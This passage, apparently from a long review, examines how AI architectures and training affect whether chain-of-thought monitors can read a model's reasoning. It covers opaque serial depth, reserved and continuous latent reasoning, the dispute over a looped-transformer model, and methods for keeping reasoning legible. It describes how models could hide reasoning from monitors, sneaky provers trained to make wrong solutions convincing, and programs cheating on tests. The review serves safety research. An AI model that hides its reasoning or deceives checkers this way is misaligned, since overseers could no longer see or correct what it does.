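The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to its bound. The depth figures are most useful for comparing designs. They count elementary operations, such as one addition, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean 11,662 steps of reasoning in the ordinary sense.

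An automatic version of the calculation gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. However, the mixture-of-experts model they tested also had fewer layers (28, versus 48 in the Gemma model), which accounts for part of the difference.

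Changing how information passes between tokens has much larger effects. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token and K the number of reasoning steps. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| Design | What can pass from step to step unread | Bound on opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations, but only upwards | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state updated at each token | (L + T) log D |
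| Continuous latent reasoning | The final activations, fed back in at the bottom | K L (log T + log D) |
| Stored memory that nobody can read | Anything an earlier query left there | None in terms of L, T and D |

A model the size of Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 steps of latent reasoning could have a depth of nearly 12 million. A text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly, has a low depth if every draft counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a draft can be readable without explaining the reasoning behind it. An ordinary chain of thought often sets out the reasoning because it imitates people who explained theirs, but successive drafts may not do this.

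### What makes a token readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition exists. They suggest testing whether someone who sees only the node can answer questions about the model's reasoning, and looking at what training rewarded the node for. To predict human writing well, a model has to use words roughly as people do. This natural-language prior is the main reason to expect a chain of thought to mean what it appears to mean. Other training goals, such as rewarding the model for solving hard problems, can weaken this prior.

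Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the prior into a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. The work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wants companies to disclose such figures. A node counts as readable under three conditions:

- The model learned to produce the node's outputs by imitating material that people understand, such as text, computer code or images.
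- Nobody has since added outputs without such an origin, apart from markers with a defined function, such as the end of a text.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats these outputs as a different kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues also specify that training must not send gradients back through the node. Gradients could adjust the node in small steps towards whatever helps the next layer, and the results might not correspond to anything in human language.

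They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer it is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the number of activations per token, S is the length of the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, 4,096 activations per token and a maximum of 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or about 2,600. The figure is not comparable with those for Gemma above, because the two papers allow different gates. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

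The third condition excludes some fluent text. Suppose a designer used a Natural Language Autoencoder to turn a model's final activations into English, then turned the English back into activations and fed them into the first layer. Every step would pass through fluent text. But because the autoencoder was trained to encode activations accurately, the words could drift from their usual meanings, so Sheffield and colleagues would not count the text as readable.

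Under the same rule, the NLS depth stays the same when ordinary training makes a chain of thought harder to read, such as when reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish or a harsh length penalty cuts it to fragments. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can know in advance, and they recommend measuring readability separately. A low NLS depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out with human meanings, but the tokens may no longer have those meanings.

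The measure has other limitations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long sequences of operations that each require very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their definition. Mamba updates a hidden state token by token, but it is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer because a circuit can reach the same result by doing most of the updates in parallel.

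They also consider a simpler rule, which would count as readable any point where only a few bits get through. This rule would need no judgement about training or meaning, but it would give a private code of short symbols the same rating as English. Researchers had already built a model that reasons in such a code.

### Reasoning in reserved tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) replaces a model's written reasoning with a short sequence of new tokens. The method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 tokens to the model's vocabulary, named with letters and given random initial representations. Before answering, the model may write only these tokens, up to 128 of them. Each can carry at most 6 bits, compared with about 17 for an ordinary token, so the whole sequence carries at most 768 bits.

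A model cannot use symbols that mean nothing to it, so the researchers introduced the tokens in stages:

1. Each training example contains a problem, a written solution, a series of abstract tokens and the answer. While processing the abstract tokens, the model can read the written solution. While producing the answer, it can read only the problem and the abstract tokens.
2. The researchers remove the written solution. The model generates abstract tokens from the problem alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.
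3. They repeat these two stages, for three rounds in all.
4. Reinforcement learning follows. The model makes several attempts at each problem, another language model scores the responses, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

The first stage is an information bottleneck in the sense of the earlier sections, and Ramji and colleagues describe it with the inequality

I(C;Y | X,Z) ≤ I(C;H | X,Z).

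Here C is the written solution, Y the answer, X the problem, Z the abstract tokens and H the activations at their positions. Any information from the solution that reaches the answer has to pass through H. In the first round, the researchers chose the abstract tokens at random, so the activations carried all the information about the solution's content, and someone reading only the tokens would have learned none of it.

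The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on school competition mathematics (MATH-500) and questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA). The token counts include the answer.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | HotpotQA score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
| Identical "pause" tokens before the answer | 78.6% | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
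| Written steps removed one by one | 88.6% | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Abstract tokens, before reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| Abstract tokens, after reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |
| Written reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |

The abstract version nearly matched written reasoning in mathematics while using 11.6 times fewer tokens, and it did slightly better than written reasoning on the other questions. Ramji and colleagues found similar results with three other models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

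It is less certain how much of the reasoning happens in the new tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model that used them did about as well as one trained to skip its written steps altogether. Reinforcement learning then improved its results, but it trained the answers as well as the abstract tokens, and the step-skipping model received no reinforcement learning. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the abstract model produced an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those were abstract, so it wrote an average of more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after them. It probably did much of its step-by-step work in that readable text.

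The best evidence that the choice of token matters comes from varying the size of the vocabulary. With only one abstract token, all messages of the same length are identical. Performance rose as the researchers increased the vocabulary to 64 abstract tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly up to 512. The model therefore seems to benefit from having different symbols, beyond any benefit from the extra computing time that longer messages provide.

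### Whether the new tokens form a language

Ramji and colleagues describe the result as a learned reasoning language. After reinforcement learning, a few tokens were very common and many were rare, roughly following Zipf's law, as word frequencies in human languages do. One token became far more common than the others, although all were equally likely when training began. The researchers suggest that the model reuses some tokens for frequent concepts and reserves others for rare ones.

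The frequencies are weak evidence for that. Random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" whose frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. Counting how often a symbol occurs cannot show what the symbol stands for, or whether it stands for the same thing in different problems.

Ramji and colleagues also shuffled the abstract tokens, which lowered accuracy on the mathematics test from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the original model before this training. Shuffling the steps of written reasoning lowered it from 92.6% to 81.6%. They take the effect of shuffling as compelling evidence of compositional behaviour. Cutting the reasoning to 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6% for the abstract version and 80.8% for the written one.

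It does show that order matters, but order also matters in a holistic code. Shuffling the digits of a telephone number makes it useless, although no digit has a meaning of its own. To demonstrate compositional structure, researchers would have to show that a token makes the same contribution wherever it appears. They could test this by editing the tokens, as Kaszyński did with agents' messages about bouncing balls.

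The sequences are discrete and short, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that auditors could study them. But the reward in training depends on the quality of the response, so training doesn't encourage any relationship between the tokens and human words, or favor a code that people could learn. Sheffield and colleagues therefore don't count the tokens as readable, and they multiply the depth of a forward pass by the number of abstract steps. At the full 128 steps, that is 128 times the depth of the same model reasoning in English, even though each English token can carry almost three times as many bits.

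### Feeding activations back instead of tokens

Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, also removes the restriction to discrete symbols. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the model feeds its final activations at one step directly into the next, without choosing a token. In a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, each step could then pass on up to 65,536 bits, about 10,000 times as many as one of the 64 abstract tokens can carry.

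These methods also learn differently. Coconut has no discrete choices to block the gradients, so they can flow back from the answer through every intermediate state, and training can adjust each state to suit the next. Ramji and colleagues report that such continuous methods still perform worse than written reasoning, which may explain why their own method uses discrete tokens.

Continuous states may be readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that the logit lens technique might translate them into the tokens they most resemble, but acknowledge that their calculation assumes the states are unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for inspecting activations could fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect these tools to become less effective as models grow.

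Some methods mix the two approaches. One passes on a weighted average of the representations of several likely next tokens. Another, the full-bandwidth transformer, writes ordinary text but also sends activations back to the lower layers. The text may look like any other chain of thought, but it no longer limits the computation, because information can also pass through the activations. A monitor would need to know the architecture to realise that the text might leave out most of the reasoning.

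### What a monitor can learn from the text

Even without a second path, a model can leave things out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments, to measure how much a monitor can learn from it. The monitor is another language model, and the evaluations ask it three kinds of question:

- **What influenced the answer.** The researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
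- **How the model reached it.** Experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model used.
- **What the result is like.** The monitor has to predict a property that the researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and guessing by coin toss scores 0.25.

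Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They also did better when models reasoned longer. During two large reinforcement learning runs, scores rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that these are only two cases and that much larger runs could have a different effect.

Model size also affected monitorability. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also took more compute to run, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". The difference in monitorability fits the argument from depth, since a larger model can do more computation before it has to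 write. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model did not fit the trend.

Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped monitors. It helped more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's reply than when they saw only the reply. So the original text had left out information that the model could still put into words.

### Whether shorter reasoning is less readable

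Longer reasoning takes more time and money, so developers have good reason to shorten it. But the model might then omit steps, leaving text that is clear but incomplete, or compress them into a shorthand that outsiders cannot follow.

Coding theory gives some reason to expect shorthand, because a cap on the number of tokens rewards putting more information into each one, which reduces the redundancy that makes English easy to read. Sheffield and colleagues mention a related argument that a stricter limit on information could make a model *more* likely to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text, but they are unsure whether it outweighs the opposing arguments.

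The experiments provide more support for omission than for shorthand. Ramji and colleagues found that training on full written solutions gave 89.8% accuracy on the mathematics test with 1,522 tokens, while removing the written steps one by one gave 88.6% with 169 tokens. The model had learned to do without most of the text rather than abbreviate it, which was possible because many of those problems need less serial computation than the solutions suggest. Dropping unnecessary steps saves far more tokens than abbreviating them would, so a model under pressure to write less may do that first. It cannot keep dropping steps on problems that need more serial computation than its depth allows, so shorthand would become worthwhile there.

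OpenAI likewise lists limits on reasoning length among the ways that reinforcement learning could harm monitoring, because they give models an incentive to reason less. Its finding that longer chains are easier to monitor fits this concern but does not isolate the effect of training with such limits. The comparison is mostly between the same models at different effort settings, and a model that reasons briefly on request may not write like one trained under a length penalty. The score also depends on what a monitor can infer from the whole text, so a short text could score lower because it contains less evidence, even if every sentence is clear.

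Text can also become harder to read without any pressure on length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained with reinforcement learning, mixed languages in its reasoning and still improved at its tasks. Ramji and colleagues cite it as a sign that good performance does not require human-readable text. The natural-language prior makes a model likely to start with readable text, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it readable.

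### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the report to an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The technique passes a token's activations through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) says studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

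Many safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, from 2023, could do little complex reasoning in a single pass. If Astra is at most twice as deep, it should still have to write down most long reasoning. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Pachocki was in effect arguing that OpenAI had used it cautiously enough to keep the model's reasoning legible.

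Depth is a better basis for the argument than the presence of a loop. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model that runs 60 layers twice can have about the same depth as one that runs 120 different layers once. On that view, looping twice is no worse for oversight than adding more layers. Doubling the depth is still significant, since they estimate that it equals years of growth under the older approach. They also think Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. Outsiders cannot check this because the depths of closed models, including GPT-4, are not public.

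Many of the critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Kahn reports that several experts feared OpenAI would normalize the technique and that other companies would extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Looped models make it easier to go further, because a developer can deepen them by running the same layers more times.

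OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. The cause is disputed. Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear, but consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as calling chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that do not depend on architectural changes.

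Another objection is that limiting the number of loops may not limit depth at all. Transformers store some activations for every token so that later tokens can read them through attention. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only what the same layer stored. To do the same, a looped model would need separate storage for every loop, but one published design saves memory by letting loops share storage.

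Suppose such a model runs ten loops per token but has storage for only five. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first loop stored. The next token's first loop reads the result of that sixth loop, so information passes from a late stage of the computation back to an early one without going through a written token. This can happen again at every later token, so the longest path that bypasses the written text grows with the text's length. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that sharing storage in this way makes NLS depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does for latent reasoning. The model would still write a chain of thought, but long serial computations would no longer have to pass through it.

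The public reports do not show that Astra shares memory across its loops. In his statement, Pachocki did not say how the model stores its activations, or whether the depth he gave was for one token or for a whole response. For an ordinary transformer that reasons in text, the two depths are the same. For a looped model with shared memory, only the depth for a whole response would show how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down.

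## Training models for readable channels: methods, costs and tests

Limiting a model's serial depth keeps its long reasoning in the text but does nothing to keep the text readable. Designers who want a readable channel also have to train for it. Researchers have tried cutting most of the connections inside a network, making a model answer from its written reasoning alone, and rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check.

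### Cutting most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all of these connections had a weight of zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many parts of the stream.

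The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other unit stayed frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

One circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark, using 12 nodes (points where the network computes, reads or writes a number) and nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

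Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket detector over the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this circuit would fail on long lists, since two open brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence of legibility, because people used their reading of the circuit to predict an unexpected error. But the circuit was not very abstract, because it relied on an average that works on short lists rather than a general rule for nesting.

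A small circuit can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third, but the same search found circuits for things the model does not do. In a nonsense task, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to get this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

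In another of Drori's tests, the full model usually chose the right pronoun whether or not the two people in a sentence had the same gender. Many circuits fitted only to sentences with different genders failed almost completely on sentences where the genders matched. Drori attributes this to the search method rather than to sparse training. He also set deleted units to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the full model. These concerns apply less to the bracket prediction because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the full model.

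In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model. In a dense model with the same design as the second sparse model, the rules held up for 1.5% of weights, and in a small ordinary language model, 0.4%. Sparsity therefore made a much larger share of weights describable, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that worked.

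### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Wider networks were both more capable and easier to interpret when the number of nonzero weights was fixed. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists scale and the computing power required as problems.

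They do not expect such models to match frontier models, so they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. These results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks.

Limiting the number of active units is more efficient than limiting connections. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal for any token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model and 50% for guessing. The two models predicted text equally well, but the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to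 do so.

When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Superposition predicts this mixing, but a layer trained to imitate another may not behave like one trained directly on text.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained transformers of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP. Storing and searching a large dictionary at each layer would normally take too much memory and computation. They instead computed each entry's direction from its index number, so the network had to learn to use directions fixed in advance. Training cost an estimated 8 to 14 times as much as training a dense model of similar ability.

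The resulting features matched or beat those of a sparse autoencoder on several tests. Because each MLP can use only what gets through its bottleneck, there is less doubt about whether the network uses these features. But positive and negative values of the same entry usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues counted them as separate features.

Starting with a trained model takes less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make such a model's attention sparse while preserving how well it predicts text. The method leaves the rest of the network dense.

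### Answering from the text alone

Readable reasoning may have no effect on a model's answer, because a model that can still see the question can ignore what it wrote. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that prevents this. The model reads a question and writes a limited amount of text, such as 100 tokens for a school mathematics problem. The same model then has to answer from that text alone, without seeing the question. The method is called Markovian because the answer depends only on the current state, which here is the text.

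Training maximises

R = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | text′),

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the correct answer. A frozen copy of the original model supplies π′ and text′, which serve as a baseline. A Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's, so the method relies partly on the natural-language prior to keep the text readable.

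Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model asked to add 15 numbers listed them and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote the running total at each step. The table compares Markovian training with similar training in which the model could still see the question.

| Test | Before training | Question removed | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
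| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. On GSM8K, a simpler version of Markovian training reached 62.2%, so the training method, rather than the bottleneck, may explain much of the gap there.

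To test whether the answer depended on the text, the researchers deleted or garbled parts of it. On average, Markovian models lost 8.9 points more accuracy than models that could see the question. The difference was 25 points on the science questions, but on addition the Markovian model lost slightly less. The design explains most of the difference, since Markovian models can't see the question and have only the text to answer from.

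Giving the text to other models was more informative. As training progressed, Llama's text also led Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much weaker model, to assign higher probability to the correct answers. This is evidence against a private code that only Llama can read. But GPT-2 could also benefit from text that states the answer without reasoning. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is enough to predict the answer, not that it shows how the model found it. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

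### Writing for a weaker reader

Text that is sufficient for one model may still be hard for a person to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, therefore limited the ability of the reader instead of the size of the message. Their training, carried out at OpenAI, repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions to mathematics problems above incorrect ones.
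2. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The researchers add these solutions to the verifier's training data, so that the same tricks will not work in the next round.

For each solution, let V′ be the verifier's score minus the average score for that problem and role. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution's correctness fits the role and −V′ when it does not. If V′ is zero or negative, the solution counts as unconvincing and gets −1, whether or not it is correct.

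OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a test in which 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution to a grade-school problem was correct. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were usually right. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. After prover-verifier training, they judged solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. This is direct evidence that writing for a weaker model can help human readers.

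The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In a follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the solutions became repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the text was hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check solutions at all and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of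 a verifier its own size.

The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it on only one kind of mathematics. It also rewards solutions that are easy to check, but these don't necessarily show how the model reached its answer.

Kim and Lee used that distinction to avoid the loss in accuracy. They trained one model to solve problems, then trained a second to rewrite its solutions for a weak verifier while keeping the same answers. When the solver was wrong, the second model lost reward for making the mistake convincing. The solver was 57.0% accurate and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

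The rewritten solutions were not tested on people. The solver's reasoning also no longer has to pass through the readable text, so a monitor would see an explanation written afterwards. In Markovian training, by contrast, the answer has to come from the text.

### Five tests for any readable channel

The main test of legibility is still how well people can predict what a system will do. Researchers can also run five tests without human readers, and these catch different faults.

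| Fault | Separate reader | Paraphrase | Edit | Leftover information | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words have swapped meanings | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| The wording carries extra information | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| The model ignores the message | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The message only states an answer already worked out | No | No | No | No | Yes |

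Testing the sender's messages on a separate reader can reveal a private code between the sender and its usual partner. This reader should know ordinary English or the official concept labels but not have trained with the sender. If it learns from the sender's messages, it can pick up any consistent code, including one with swapped words, so its learning speed is more informative than its eventual success. A reader's success shows that the message contains enough information for the task, but not that the sender relied on the message's stated content.

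A paraphrase test should change a message's words, order and layout but keep its meaning. If performance falls, either the original wording carried information or the paraphrase lost content, so someone has to check the paraphrases. Deleting or garbling text, as Viteri and colleagues did, cannot distinguish these explanations because it damages both wording and meaning. A message that passes the test can still be false, as the invented details in Natural Language Autoencoders' explanations showed.

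Editing is a more direct test of meaning. Researchers should write down the expected effect first and compare it with the effect of an unrelated edit of similar size. These precautions matter because, as Drori's nonsense task shows, someone free to choose among thousands of changes can make a network do something it never normally does. It is also better to look for a consequence not stated in the edit, as in the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty".

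Measuring leftover information means estimating

I(T;X | M),

the information that the message T provides about the input X beyond its stated meaning M. In practice, researchers train one predictor on the whole message and another on the stated meaning alone, then compare how well they recover some other property of the input. If the first does better on new cases, the channel leaks. If it does not, the result covers only the properties and predictors that the researchers tried, which is why such a test missed the leak of an object's shape in one concept model. The test also cannot show whether the model uses the extra information.

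The last test is to have the model do the task without the channel. If it solves a problem just as well without writing anything, it did not need its written reasoning, and the text may be incomplete or irrelevant. A model that fails may need the content of the text, or only the extra computation that writing allows. Replacing the text with meaningless filler of the same length helps to distinguish these explanations. Researchers should also train the model to answer directly, since it may otherwise fail only because the format is unfamiliar. Even if the model clearly needs the text, the text may leave out part of its reasoning.

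### Reporting how much reasoning can stay hidden

Outsiders cannot run these tests on a company's internal models and often don't know how they work. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* set out what companies could disclose. It was published on September 10, 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra amid a dispute over the model's design.

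Companies would regularly report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their general-purpose models. The reports would cover every model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures without seeing the architecture, possibly by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

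Instead of measuring depth, or in addition to it, companies could compare what models can do without a chain of thought with what they can do overall. If a new design improved performance without a chain of thought much more than past trends would predict, the model could probably do more reasoning without writing it down. This comparison measures the ability itself rather than what the architecture allows. But unlike measuring depth, it requires a trained model and a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance.

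Redwood Research acknowledges in its companion document that depth does not capture a switch from communicating in words to exchanging activations if each agent is already deeply recurrent. The proposal therefore also asks companies to describe how agents communicate and store memories. Companies would publish their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results.

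They would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and say roughly how much research effort goes into designs that could hide more reasoning. Redwood Research accepts that this would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it. The proposal is only a request, and a company that expects an awkward result has a reason to decline.

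Disclosure would not make readable channels cheaper. If Mack and colleagues' estimate held at larger scales, a training run that costs $100 million for a dense model would cost between $800 million and $1.4 billion with their bottlenecks. Looped models and unreadable reasoning tokens, by contrast, could save computing power. A company that keeps a readable channel pays the full cost but shares the safety benefits with everyone else, so a competitor can gain by dropping its own.

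This pressure favours methods like Kim and Lee's, which add a readable explanation without restricting the model that finds the answer. Such explanations may help users check results, but they don't limit how much hidden reasoning the model can do. Redwood Research wants reports to include prototypes, partly because a company can more easily abandon a hard-to-monitor design early in its development.
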